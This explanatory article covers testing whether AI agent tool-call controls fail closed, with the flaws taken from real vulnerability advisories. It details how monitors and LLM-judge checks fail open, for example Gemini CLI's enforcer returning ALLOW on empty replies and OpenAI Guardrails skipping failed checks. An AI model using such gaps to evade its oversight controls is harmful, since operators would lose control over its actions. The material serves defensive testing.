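# Testing that AI agent safety controls fail closed

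## What failing closed means for an agent's safety controls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The agent acts through tool calls. Each call names a tool, such as "send e-mail" or "issue refund", and gives it arguments, such as an address or an amount. An organisation can put a control, also called a guardrail or gate, between the agent and its tools. The control checks each call before it runs and blocks any that isn't allowed.

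A safety control fails closed if it refuses an action whenever it cannot establish that the policy permits it. It fails open if the action runs when the control errs, lacks an input or does not respond. The difference matters because controls depend on other software, some of which will eventually break. Both kinds of control behave the same way when everything works, so a test has to create a problem deliberately, such as an unresponsive database, an empty field or an approval already used for another payment, and check whether the action is refused.

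### From the agent to the tool

The tool an agent calls might not reject forbidden requests. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes two benchmarks for tool-using agents, τ-bench and τ²-bench, in which some tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. The policy is in a document that the model is instructed to follow. If the model misapplies it, the agent can, for example, cancel a non-refundable booking without any tool raising an error.

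A separate control is therefore needed, and it has two parts. The enforcement point intercepts each call, queries the decision point, and then lets the call run or blocks it. The decision point evaluates the request against the policy and returns allow, deny or ask a person. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives pseudo-code for this sequence, in which the decision point also considers stored state such as remaining budgets and earlier calls. If the call is denied, the agent gets an error. If a person must decide, the enforcement point requests approval and returns an error if the person refuses. If the call is allowed or approved, the enforcement point cleans up the arguments where the policy requires it, runs the tool, redacts the output and logs the outcome.

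The call has to wait until the check finishes. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system in which a hook in the agent framework holds every call until the decision comes back, which takes a median of 53 milliseconds. The hook runs outside the model's reasoning, so a hidden instruction in a web page may cause the model to request a call but does not switch off the check.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the third answer, asking a person, is what separates control of actions from ordinary access control, because some actions are lawful but consequential enough that a person should review them first. Uchibeke's specification also includes such an answer, but the reference implementation did not yet support it in March 2026.

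Take a customer-service agent that may issue refunds on its own up to 100 dollars and needs a person's approval above that. It requests a refund of 450 dollars. Before the control can allow the call, it has to read:

- the call itself: which tool, how much, in what currency, to which customer and for which order;
- the agent's identity and role, and whether its credential is genuine and still in force;
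- the policy in its current version, with the 100-dollar threshold in it;
- the approval: that a person with the authority to give one did so, for this refund, and that nobody has withdrawn it or used it already;
- running totals, if the policy caps refunds per day or calls per minute;
- any stop switch that an operator has thrown for this agent or this tool.

These things are kept in different places. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) documents one working system, Oathpost. Its decision point reads stop switches and pending approvals from a relational database, and counters and budgets from an in-memory store. It evaluates the policy twice, once in a separate policy engine and once in its own process. Any of these services can stop, freeze or slow down, and so can the network between them. A 20-dollar refund would need everything on the list except the approval.

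### Permission rather than exclusion

The standard advice on what to do when one of those readings fails appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, reads: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The default is no access, and the mechanism identifies the conditions under which access is allowed.

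Their reason is that designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of the objects they are protecting, and the code will have errors in it. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to make it refuse access it should have granted, which is safe, and someone soon notices. If the mechanism lists what to exclude instead, a mistake tends to let access through and may go unseen in normal use.

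If a control wrongly refuses a 450-dollar refund, the annoyed customer files a support ticket, which leads to a bug report, but if it wrongly pays the refund, the customer is happy and the only trace is a ledger entry. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about how people notice faults remains convincing, though they offer no measurements to support it and present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

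They add that the principle applies to the underlying implementation as well as to outward behaviour, and the implementation is where a programmer can most easily lose it. The pseudo-code in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* uses the exclusion form, returning an error on a denial or a rejected approval and running the tool in every other case. If the evaluation step returned an empty value, the pseudo-code would issue the refund. The listing is only a sketch, and a real implementation may well check the value elsewhere. But the permission form, which runs the tool only if the answer is ALLOW, takes very little code. Uchibeke uses this form, specifying that the call cannot execute unless the decision is ALLOW.

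### The property under test

What a tester wants to establish fits in a sentence: a call runs only if the enforcement point has received a valid, current ALLOW for exactly that call. Write *c* for a call and *a* for an answer that reached the enforcement point before the call ran. Then:

$$\mathrm{ran}(c) \implies \exists a:\ \mathrm{answer}(a)=\mathrm{ALLOW} \,\land\, \mathrm{valid}(a) \,\land\, \mathrm{current}(a) \,\land\, \mathrm{call}(a)=c$$

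Because the arrow points only one way, the formula doesn't require the control to run a call that has its ALLOW. A control that refused every call would satisfy the formula and be useless. The formula doesn't cover the harm that refusals cause.

Shaw tests a similar formula. For a role that must fail closed, a call runs only if the client received a decision on its request and the decision that took effect was ALLOW. Shaw considers benign faults, in which a component stops, hangs, slows down or runs out of space, and assumes that the decision point, the database and the operator are honest. Under those assumptions, the formula needs no clause against forged or stale answers, but a control that faces forged and replayed approvals needs such clauses.

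*Valid* means that the answer came unaltered from the decision point, and that the decision point had first read everything the policy calls for. Uchibeke requires a denial if the agent's credential is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable. Oathpost is more lenient with roles that lack its strictest settings. When the store of counters is down, the decision point treats the counters as zero, notes that it did not evaluate the affected rules, and decides anyway. An ALLOW returned this way comes unaltered from the decision point, but it relies on counters that the decision point did not read.

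*Current* means that the answer has not expired, been withdrawn or been used up. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, and said that a system that does so must update the result whenever the authority changes. The final condition limits the ALLOW to a specific tool, set of arguments and occasion. An ALLOW for a 45-dollar refund does not cover a 450-dollar refund to the same customer, and an ALLOW for 450 dollars covers only one payment. An answer of "ask a person" is not an ALLOW. The refund must wait until someone has approved it and the decision point, with that approval on file, returns ALLOW.

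### Why ordinary tests pass either way

A developer usually tests the refund control with every service running, by trying a small refund, a large one with approval, a large one without, and perhaps one that a person turned down. Suppose one candidate enforcement point runs a call only on ALLOW, and another runs it unless the answer is DENY or "ask a person".

| Refund request | Answer received | Runs only on ALLOW | Runs unless told otherwise |
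|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | ALLOW | runs | runs |
| 450 dollars, approved | ALLOW | runs | runs |
| 450 dollars, no approval yet | ask a person | waits | waits |
| 450 dollars, approval refused | DENY | blocked | blocked |
| 450 dollars, decision point down | none | blocked | runs |
| 450 dollars, answer garbled | unreadable | blocked | runs |

Both candidates pass the developer's whole suite. They differ only when the decision point is down or returns a garbled answer, and tests with good inputs and working services never create those conditions. In terms of the formula, every refund that ran during the ordinary tests had a real ALLOW behind it, so the implication could not have come out false. To test it, a tester has to remove or corrupt the ALLOW and then check whether the money moved. This is a negative test, which passes only if the system refuses.

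Negative tests don't prove that a control fails closed, however many of them pass. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. A single refund that runs without a proper ALLOW shows that the control doesn't always fail closed, but repeated refusals support the claim only for the kinds of trouble that the testers thought to cause.

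### What the property leaves out

A control can fail closed and still enforce a bad policy. If someone enters the approval threshold as 1,000 dollars when the company meant 100, the control will find that a 450-dollar payment is under the limit and issue a valid ALLOW. The payment goes through even though the control satisfies the formula for failing closed. Catching this mistake requires tests whose expected answers come from people who know what the company wanted.

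Failing closed also doesn't cover calls that never reach the control, for instance because the agent has a second route to the payment system. Saltzer and Schroeder address these calls with a separate principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Uchibeke likewise lists "non-bypassability" separately from "fail-closed", and bases it on the assumption that the agent framework calls the hook.

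*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports a fault in Oathpost, Shaw's own system, that helps to distinguish these cases. The study sends the same requests through enforcement points in four different places, all governed by the same policy. Some requests contained a very large whole number that one enforcement point, a hook for coding agents, could not convert into the form it needed, so the hook never consulted the decision point. The policy was right, and so was the decision point, which denied such a call when the other enforcement points sent it. The agent had not bypassed the control either, since the call reached the hook in the ordinary way. Sessions set to fail closed refused the call but left no record of a decision, while sessions set to fail open did not stop it and only increased a counter of missing evidence.

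Oathpost has an "enforce" mode, in which a denied call does not run, and a separate fail mode for when no usable answer comes back. The fail mode is open by default. If an operator switches a role to "enforce" without also changing the fail mode, the control blocks denied calls but still fails open, letting a call run when no usable answer comes back.

### Failing open as a design choice

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-developed catalogue of software and hardware flaws. Its entry *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state, such as the most permissive access restrictions, when more secure options are available. According to MITRE, designers typically do this because they want the product to "fail functional", which reduces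 administration and support costs. At the least, the design gives administrators a false sense of security.

MITRE's definition is about design, but a tester also cares about implementation errors. The refund goes out whether a designer chose that behavior or a programmer forgot a branch. MITRE observes that most publicly reported cases come from implementation errors. Design faults are hard to fix and people rarely report them, so the catalogue had few examples as of January 2008. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the weakness is rare.

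More recently, the subject has gained attention from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose ranking of web application risks many developers use as a checklist. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) adds "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" in tenth place, covering 24 catalogued weaknesses that involve improper error handling, logical errors, failing open and similar responses to abnormal conditions. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists CWE-636 alongside more basic mistakes, such as failing to handle a missing parameter, not checking a return value, and omitting the default case in an expression with several conditions. The last of these is roughly the mistake in the enforcement point that runs a refund unless told otherwise.

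OWASP had data on more than 2.8 million applications, but warns that such data largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically. The data are about web applications and don't show how often agents' controls fail open.

Refusing is sometimes unsafe. If a building loses power during a fire, its exit doors should unlock, though a lock that guarded only the stock would stay shut. Engineers call a device fail-safe if it endangers nobody when it breaks, and fail-secure or fail-closed if it still keeps intruders out when it breaks. By these definitions, Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" are fail-secure. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an ordinary shop's emergency exit, which is both fail-safe and fail-secure because insiders can leave through it in an emergency but outsiders cannot enter.

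For refunds, failing closed is usually also the safe outcome, because the company can pay a refused refund later but may never recover one it paid by mistake. If an agent's tool call unlocks a fire door or summons an ambulance, blocking the call could be dangerous, so somebody has to decide which state is safe before anyone can test for it.

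## Missing, empty and malformed inputs

Once a company has decided that its refund control should refuse when in doubt, the easiest way to test it is to send a request with a missing field, an empty list or a value the control cannot parse. The tester doesn't have to stop a service or forge a credential. Several widely used products have let an action through after receiving such a request.

### How absence becomes permission

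A program can end up paying refunds that lack approval by accident, through a series of changes that each look reasonable. Suppose a programmer adds a check that refuses any request whose approval status isn't "approved". Small refunds need no approval, so their requests have no status field, and the program crashes when it tries to read one. The programmer therefore makes the check run only if the field is present. Every test that includes a status now gives the right result, but the program also pays a 450-dollar request that needs approval and lacks the field, because the check never runs.

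An empty list can also make a control fail open. Suppose a setting lists the customers an agent may refund. The list is empty on a fresh installation, and the programmer wants the product to work before anyone has filled it in, so the code checks the list only if it has entries. An empty list then means "no restriction". If somebody later clears the list to stop all refunds, or a faulty update wipes it, the agent can refund anyone.

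GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a public list of flaws filed under MITRE's CWE-636, includes a July 2026 case in Grav, a content management system. Users with only basic permission to use one of Grav's APIs could create, read, change and delete objects in any directory that had no permission settings of its own. A negative test is to delete the settings from a directory that such a user cannot open and check that the user still cannot open it.

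Code can also go wrong when it checks that every item in a collection is acceptable, because an empty collection passes. In Python, the built-in function `all` returns True for an empty list. A control that pays a refund if every listed approver has signed will pay it without any signatures if the list of approvers is empty.

Each of these programs allows an action when it finds no reason to refuse, which is the exclusion form that Saltzer and Schroeder advised against. A negative test that uses a wrong value won't reveal the mistake, because the programs correctly refuse a rejected approval, a customer who isn't on the list or an approver who hasn't signed. The tester has to omit the value or send an empty one. An absent field, an empty string, an empty list and a null value can each take a different path through the code, so each needs a test.

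### Intel's zero-character comparison

An advisory from Intel (2017) describes a critical flaw (CVE-2017-5689) in its Active Management Technology (AMT) and related products. AMT lets an administrator manage a computer over the network, even when the computer is switched off, as long as it still has power and a network connection. The flaw let a network attacker with no privileges take control of these features. It was in firmware for seven generations of Intel Core processors.

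*Silent Bob is Silent* (2017) explains the cause, which Intel's advisory does not. The paper is from Embedi, the security company whose researcher Maksim Malyutin reported the flaw. AMT's login page uses digest authentication, which avoids sending the password itself. The server sends a challenge, and the user's browser combines it with the password to compute a string of characters, the response, which it sends back. The server then computes the correct response and compares the two strings.

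For the comparison, the firmware used a standard function that takes two strings and the number of characters to compare. The programmer should have supplied the length of the server's own string. Instead, the firmware took the length from the string that the user had sent. Write *r* for the correct response, *u* for the submitted one and |*u*| for the number of characters in it. The firmware accepted the login if:

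$$u_i = r_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } |u|$$

If the submitted response is empty, |*u*| is zero and the function has no positions to compare. It finds no difference, so the firmware treats the strings as a match. A sound check would first require the two strings to have the same length.

Tenable's *Rediscovering the Intel AMT Vulnerability* (2017) describes how the company's researchers found the flaw before its details were public. They knew only that it was a logic flaw, and guessed that it was in the login. They had once reported a flaw in another product that let the attacker control how many characters the program compared, so they tried sending part of a correct response. The login succeeded. It also succeeded when they cut the response to a single digit, and then to nothing. Intel confirmed on 4 May 2017 that this was the flaw it had disclosed three days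 earlier.

A wrong password entered in an ordinary browser would still have failed, because the browser would have sent a full-length response and the firmware would have compared all of it. A test suite with one correct and one incorrect login would therefore have passed on every affected version. A login with a blank response exposes the flaw, and a test should check that the firmware refuses it. A published script for the network scanner Nmap, *http-vuln-cve2017-5689*, checks for this flaw, and Tenable released a check for its own scanner. Intel's detection tool looks for affected firmware versions instead, which helps owners of those computers but would not find the same mistake in a different product.

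### Two checks that OpenClaw skipped

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can operate through chat services, including the workplace chat system Mattermost. An operator can set a policy for direct messages to the agent. To determine whether a message is direct, OpenClaw uses the channel type attached to each Mattermost event. According to the project's advisory for CVE-2026-53837, published in OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an event with no channel type could continue without the intended policy decision.

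The advisory contains no code, but a handler that applied the direct-message policy only when the type was "direct" would behave this way. A tester who only typed messages into Mattermost would be unlikely to notice, because ordinary events carry a type. The obvious negative test is to confirm that the policy refuses a direct message, then remove the channel type from the same event, feed it to the handler again and check that the agent still doesn't process the message.

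The second flaw, CVE-2026-53852, concerns the permissions, or scopes, of a device that an operator has paired with OpenClaw. When a device pairs again, a guard is meant to limit its scopes to those the requester may grant. The project's advisory in GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026) explains that in affected versions, a request with an empty set of scopes could skip the guard and give the device broader scopes than the requester was entitled to grant. NVD's *CVE-2026-53852* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes authenticated operators restoring these broader scopes.

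Running the guard on the empty request might not have helped. Let *R* be the scopes requested, *C* the scopes that the caller may grant, and *G* the scopes that the device holds afterwards. A guard that checks whether *R* lies within *C* will pass an empty *R*, because the empty set lies within every set. The harm is in *G*. Some part of the software evidently took an empty request to mean that the device should keep or regain its old scopes, so the condition that matters is:

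$$G \subseteq C$$

In the negative test, an operator with narrow permissions re-pairs a device that used to have broad ones, and sends an empty set of scopes. The tester then lists what the device can do. The test fails if the device holds any permission that the operator couldn't have granted. Accepting the request is not a failure in itself, since a device with no scopes is harmless.

Both flaws were modest, with the missing channel type scoring 6.3 and the empty scope 2.3 on the common ten-point severity scale. The project noted in each case that the impact depends on how the operator has configured the software. OpenClaw fixed the scope flaw in version 2026.4.25 and the channel flaw in version 2026.5.6. Neither advisory reports an attack. The two cases show that programmers still make these mistakes in agent software, but they are too few to estimate how often.

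### Two missing files are better than one

The tool nono-cli runs AI agents inside a sandbox, which limits what they can access on the computer. Users can install add-ons called packs from a registry. Before using a pack, nono-cli is supposed to verify it against two local files: a lockfile with an entry for each installed pack, and a "trust bundle" with evidence of where the pack came from.

GitLab's *nono-cli's registry pack verification can fail open when provenance metadata is absent* (2026) states that "deleting security metadata should not make a pack easier to run." When testers removed the files, nono-cli refused to load a pack if only the lockfile entry was missing and the trust bundle was present, but the pack could load if both were missing.

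The full advisory, which GCVE reproduces, traces this to code that treated the lockfile entry as optional. The code raised an error if it found a trust bundle without a matching entry, but raised none if the bundle was missing too. The consequences could be serious because a pack can include session hooks, which are pieces of code that run on the user's computer outside the sandbox. An unverified pack could therefore run code beyond the limits the sandbox was meant to place on the agent.

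The advisory includes the negative test, in three steps:

1. Delete the lockfile. The tool refuses the pack.
2. Delete the trust bundle as well. The pack loads.
3. Put the trust bundle back. The tool refuses the pack again.

A tester who stopped after the first step would have reported that nono-cli fails closed. Removing one input at a time misses faults that appear only when two inputs are absent together, though it is a sensible way to begin. Two files have four combinations of present and absent, and the six inputs to the refund control have 64, few enough for a computer to try them all.

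The recommended fix is to refuse the pack unless both the lockfile entry and a valid trust bundle are present. The maintainers released a corrected version, 0.61.3. Their advisory calls the resulting verification "monotonic", meaning that removing evidence can never turn a failure into a successful launch.

### The monotonic rule applied to refunds

The same rule extends to a control with three answers if the answers have an order. Deny is the strictest, ask a person comes next, and allow is the loosest. Write *D*(*E*) for the decision that the control reaches on a set of evidence *E*. If *E′* is what remains after somebody has removed part of *E*, the rule is:

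$$E' \subseteq E \implies D(E') \le D(E), \qquad \text{deny} < \text{ask} < \text{allow}$$

The faulty version of nono-cli broke this rule. It reached "deny" with the trust bundle alone and "allow" with no evidence at all.

The rule doesn't test whether the first decision was right. A control that allows every request satisfies it, since its answer never changes. A tester also can't find a violation by starting from a refund that the control allows, because no answer is looser than ALLOW. If the control loses the agent's credential and pays the refund anyway, its decision hasn't changed, so it still satisfies the rule. It fails the main property, however, because its ALLOW is not valid.

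A tester therefore needs to try removing each input from two kinds of refund. The first is a valid refund, which must no longer be payable once the input is missing. The second is a refund that the control already stops, and removing the input must not make it easier to pay. The table shows both tests for the refund control with the 100-dollar threshold, with one input removed at a time.

| Input removed | Approved 450-dollar refund becomes | Refund that the control already stops | Misreading that would loosen the decision |
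|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | deny | 450 dollars, not yet approved (ask) | no amount means zero, which is under the threshold |
| Agent's credential | deny | 50 dollars, expired credential (deny) | no credential means a trusted internal program |
| Approval threshold | deny | 450 dollars, not yet approved (ask) | no threshold means no limit |
| Approval record | ask | 450 dollars, approval refused (deny) | no record means that nobody has decided yet |
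| Running total for the day | deny | 50 dollars, daily cap used up (deny) | no total means nothing spent |
| Stop switch | deny | 50 dollars, agent stopped (deny) | no switch means the agent may run |

Some of the denials in the second column are optional. If a refund request has no running total, a company could send it to a person for approval instead, and the decision would still be stricter, changing from allow to ask. But that person would need to know the total was missing, or they might approve a refund that exceeds the cap.

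The violation in the approval record row is milder than the others. If a manager has refused the 450-dollar refund and the record of that refusal disappears, the control requests approval again. No money has moved, but the decision has changed from deny to ask, and the agent gets a second chance, perhaps with a different manager.

### Evidence that counts against an action

In the nono-cli case, a valid lockfile entry and trust bundle count in favour of permitting a pack, so it is natural for their removal to lead to a refusal. A refused approval, an exhausted budget and a stop switch are reasons to deny permission, so a control that loses one of them has fewer reasons to refuse.

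If the monotonic rule covers only approvals, credentials and other evidence in favour of an action, a control can satisfy it and still fail open whenever it loses a prohibition. Suppose the control stores a stop switch as a record that exists only when an operator has stopped the agent. The control denies a 50-dollar refund when the record exists and allows it when there is no record. Deleting the record therefore changes the decision from deny to allow, even though the control is working as designed.

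The remedy is to make the answer a required input. The control must read either "stopped" or "not stopped", and it denies the refund if it gets neither. Likewise, it accepts a credential only after successfully reading the revocation list and confirming that the credential is not on it. For approvals, the store might return "none yet", "granted", "refused" or "withdrawn". The control asks a person if the store returns "none yet", but denies the action if the store returns nothing. For its more lenient roles, Shaw's Oathpost makes the mistake described in the table's row for running totals.

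Requiring the control to read the list successfully protects against the loss of the whole list, but not of a single line in it. If somebody deletes one revoked credential from an otherwise readable list, a lookup returns a definite but wrong answer, that the credential has not been revoked. The control can detect the deletion only through a separate check, such as verifying a signature over the complete list.

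Prohibitions can also disappear before the control reads them. GitLab's *nono-py's policy JSON accepts unknown security fields* (2026) reports that nono-py, a related Python package, accepted policy files with unrecognised security fields. If an operator misspelled a restriction or used one that the package did not support, the package could ignore it without warning, and the operator would believe it was in force. A negative test for this is to misspell a restriction on purpose and check that the software rejects the policy file.

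### Reporting an error and carrying on

A malformed input is one that the program receives but cannot interpret. For example, an amount might be a word instead of a number, or a message might be cut off halfway. Programs often detect the problem but then respond incorrectly.

The advisory for CVE-2026-40249 describes such a fault in free5GC, open-source software for the core of a 5G mobile network. It concerns a component that stores policy data, including subscriptions that determine who receives notifications about changes. As the copy in GCVE sets out, the code that handles a request to update a subscription works like this:

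1. It reads the body of the request. If that fails, it sends the client a server error.
2. It tries to parse the body into a subscription. If that fails, it tells the client that the request was malformed.
3. It calls the routine that updates the stored subscription.

Neither error branch ends with a `return` statement, so after sending the error, the program continues to the third step and calls the update routine with data that may be empty or only partly filled in. Other handlers in the same file do return after an error. The proposed patch adds the two missing statements and corrects how the code passes the subscription to the parser.

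The missing statements are certainly a mistake, but the evidence that they cause harm is incomplete. According to the advisory, the faulty path is confirmed from the code, but nobody has yet demonstrated an unwanted change to a subscription in a running system. Such a change might not occur, because the update routine or the storage behind it might reject the bad data.

A runtime test could show whether the program still updates the subscription after it fails to parse a request. The client receives an error either way, so a test that checks only the error message passes on the faulty version. The tester should send a request that the component cannot parse and compare the stored subscription before and after. For a refund control, the tester should check the payment ledger. If a refund goes through despite the error, an agent may reasonably assume that it failed and request it again, and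 the company could pay twice.

### Reading an error code as success

The opposite mistake occurs when one part of a program reports an error and another part treats it as a success. Functions often return their results as numbers, and in the C programming language any nonzero number counts as "true".

*Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009), OpenSSL's advisory for CVE-2008-5077, describes a bug in a library that many programs use for encrypted connections. The OpenSSL function that checks a digital signature has three possible results, but several other functions in the library treated it as though it had two.

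| Signature | Result | Caller accepts anything but zero | Caller accepts only numbers above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | accepts | accepts |
| wrong | 0 | refuses | refuses |
| impossible to check | −1 | accepts | refuses |

A malformed signature could therefore pass as valid. An attacker who controlled a server, or who sat between it and the client, could use this to bypass the client's check of the server's identity. The patch replaces tests for zero or non-zero with tests for a number above zero. It changes thirteen comparisons in ten files, one of which is OpenSSL's own test program.

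A well-formed but incorrect signature produces a zero, and both kinds of caller refuse it. To expose the flaw, the negative test has to present a malformed signature and check that the client ends the connection. The flaw affected clients connecting to servers with DSA or ECDSA keys, but not RSA keys, so testing a malformed signature only with RSA would have missed it.

OpenSSL advised other projects to audit their use of the function in case they had misread its result in the same way. *Multiple OpenSSL signature verification API misuses* (Drewry, 2009) listed nine other packages that misread the results of this function or a similar one. They included NTP, which synchronises computers' clocks, and BIND, which translates domain names into network addresses. The function returns one of three results in a form that makes it easy to check for only two, and since so many programmers made the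 same mistake, this design is probably part of the cause.

Five years later, a similar confusion came to light in GnuTLS, another library for encrypted connections. If certain errors occurred while GnuTLS was verifying a certificate, it reported that verification had succeeded (Hoger, 2014, *CVE-2014-0092 gnutls*). A certificate is a signed document used to confirm a server's identity, so an attacker could impersonate a server with a specially made certificate that no trusted authority had issued. The flaw affected every version of the library, according to the project's notice, reproduced in Alpine Linux's *gnutls*.

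In GnuTLS, the confusion was inside the verification code. Melissa Elliott, a researcher at the security company Veracode, told the security news site Threatpost that the code was supposed to return true or false, but some of the functions it relied on reported errors as negative numbers. The code passed these on without converting them to "false". Because any nonzero number counts as true, the certificate was treated as valid.

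Zeek's *Dissecting the GnuTLS Bug* (2014) supplied a negative test for this flaw, using certificates that a corrected version of GnuTLS had to refuse. The team behind Zeek, a network monitoring tool, set up a public server with a certificate that triggered the error and invited people to connect with their own copies of GnuTLS. They also offered the certificates as a file for offline testing.

The team also searched more than 1.8 million certificates, gathered from over 50 billion connections, for any that would trigger the error in the way they had found. They had found none when they wrote, though the search was still running. A tester who relied on certificates from real traffic would have been very unlikely to discover the flaw. To find it, someone had to construct a bad certificate deliberately or generate many with a program, as in fuzzing.

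A verification command can also return the wrong result when it has no evidence to check. GitHub's command-line tool has a command that verifies attestations, which are signed statements about how a piece of software was produced. OSV's *gh attestation verify returns incorrect exit code during verification* (2025) records that the command returned the wrong exit code when there were no attestations. An exit code is the number that signals success or failure to the calling program, so a script that relied on it could mistake software with no attestations for verified software. The negative test is to run the command on software without attestations and require an exit code that signals failure.

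An agent's decision point is especially easy to misread this way because it has three valid answers besides an error. It might return 1 for allow, 0 for deny, 2 for ask a person and −1 for an error. An enforcement point that checks only for a non-zero number will pay a refund on three of those four codes, including the 2 that should have sent the request to a manager. The same mistake can occur when a language model acts as judge and the program cannot parse its reply. To test for it, a tester can replace the decision point with a stub, a small program that returns whatever the tester chooses, and send each code in turn, along with a few undefined ones. The ledger should show a payment only for the 1.

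## Checks made by a language model

A program can't easily enforce a rule such as "refund customers whose complaint is reasonable", because it can't determine what is reasonable by comparing numbers or names. A developer can instead make a language model the decision point, giving it the policy and the proposed tool call and having it decide. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that judges the coding agent's tool calls and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer model that decides whether the coding agent Codex may act outside its sandbox, and cautions that this is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

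The model's answer is text, which ordinary code has to convert into "allow", "deny" or "ask a person" before the enforcement point can act on it. If the conversion goes wrong, the control can fail open even when the model's judgement is good.

### Turning text into a verdict

Suppose the refund control sends a model the refund policy and a request for a $450 refund, with instructions to reply only "ALLOW", "DENY" or "ASK". The model usually complies, but its reply might be empty, cut off, in the wrong format or a refusal to discuss the matter. If the call to the model fails, there is no reply.

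A model's settings can cause an empty reply. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a medical retrieval system built on Gemma 4 26B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning went into a separate field and the response field came back empty, without an error, unless the program explicitly turned this feature off. A refund control with the same problem would read an empty string for every refund.

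Sometimes a model replies at length without giving a verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares several models that label text as safe or unsafe. For one of them, the evaluation program searched the reply for a label, then for the code of a hazard category. If the model had written a long analysis containing neither, the program recorded "safe". In a benchmark, this affects only that model's score, but the same fallback in a control would let the action run.

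A model can also fail to return a verdict. A classifier has to read a dangerous command to assess it, and a safety filter may block the request because it contains that command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code denies the action if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request or if the classifier's reply doesn't parse. It shows the user a different message from the one for an ordinary denial, so the user knows that no rule was broken. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action, or aborts the run if no user is present, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*.

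OpenAI Guardrails, a library that developers can add to their own agents, has the opposite default. If a check fails to execute, the library reports that the check found nothing wrong, and the agent continues. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a typo in a configuration file could disable a check on every call without anyone noticing. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although for a refund control it means failing open. Developers who want an error to stop the agent must turn on "Fail-Secure Mode".

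Google Cloud offers a similar check made by a language model for customer-service agents. Its FailOpen setting determines what happens after an error. By default, the check skips short messages even when no error occurs.

A tester can check these defaults by misspelling the model's name in the configuration, or by replacing the model with a stub that returns an empty string, a truncated verdict or a refusal. Each time, the tester requests a refund that the policy forbids and checks the ledger for a payment. If the product skips short messages, one of the forbidden requests should be very short.

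### Comparing code with what it should check

Vendors' documentation covers only a few products and describes how they are meant to behave. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 40 popular open-source agent systems. They found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Only some of these are safety checks; at others, the model chooses the next tool, summarises a conversation or writes code. Of the outputs, 48% help to decide what the program does next or are themselves executed, and no person sees 73% of those.

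A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so reading the code can't reveal it. Weng and colleagues needed a separate statement of what each call site ought to check, which they called its expected contract. They gave the work to four AI agents that each saw different material:

1. A specification agent reads the call site and describes what it is for, leaving out how the code does it.
2. A derivation agent sees only this description. It lists the conditions that the program should enforce before the call, in the prompt and after the reply. Each condition needs a concrete example of a failure that could happen without it.
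3. An extraction agent sees only the code, and lists the conditions that the code enforces.
4. A comparison agent matches the two lists and gives a verdict on each expected condition.

Three of the researchers then reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments in all. Two worked independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. When they reviewed the expected contracts, they too worked without seeing the code.

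The description is the weak point because the agent that writes it has read the code and might repeat the code's omissions. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as too close to the implementation, but excluding them changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. The contracts are still opinions about what a program should do, and other analysts might have written somewhat different ones.

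Checks are usually judged by whether they exist, and 82% of call sites had them in code both before and after the call. But only 5.3% met their whole expected contract, and the median call site met a third of it. The 5.3% figure is strict because a single unmet condition disqualifies a call site, even if the omission is harmless. Still, 63% of all the expected conditions were unmet, most of them because the code covered only some values or paths. Programs tended to check the form of a reply, such as whether it parsed, and to neglect its content, such as whether the model had picked a tool it was offered.

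Weng and colleagues classed 146 of the gaps, spread over 30 of the 40 systems, as fail-open handling, in which the program responds to an invalid reply by substituting a default or passing the failure on as a normal result. Such handling was especially common among the "conflicting" verdicts, which mean that the code permits what the contract forbids, and accounted for 57 of those 130 verdicts.

### An ALLOW that nobody gave

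Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional policy enforcer that can fail open. The enforcer sends a model the proposed tool call and a security policy, and the model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. Weng and colleagues found that the enforcer's code returns ALLOW if the reply is empty, if it doesn't parse or if the request fails. When a tool has no policy, the model judges the call against an empty one. Five of the enforcer function's six return paths allow the call, and only a reply that parses can lead to a denial.

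Gemini CLI has two later guards that fail closed, blocking the call if a checker raises an error. Neither ever fires, because the enforcer has already converted the error into an ordinary ALLOW, much as the callers of OpenSSL's function read an error code as success. In the formula for failing closed, this answer equals ALLOW but isn't valid, because the model never made a decision. The guards can't distinguish it from a valid ALLOW.

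A developer who tested either guard alone, with a checker that raised an error, would see it block the call and might conclude that the whole control fails closed. The developer would find the flaw only by testing the full chain with a model that returns nothing and checking whether the tool runs.

### Approval by default in STORM

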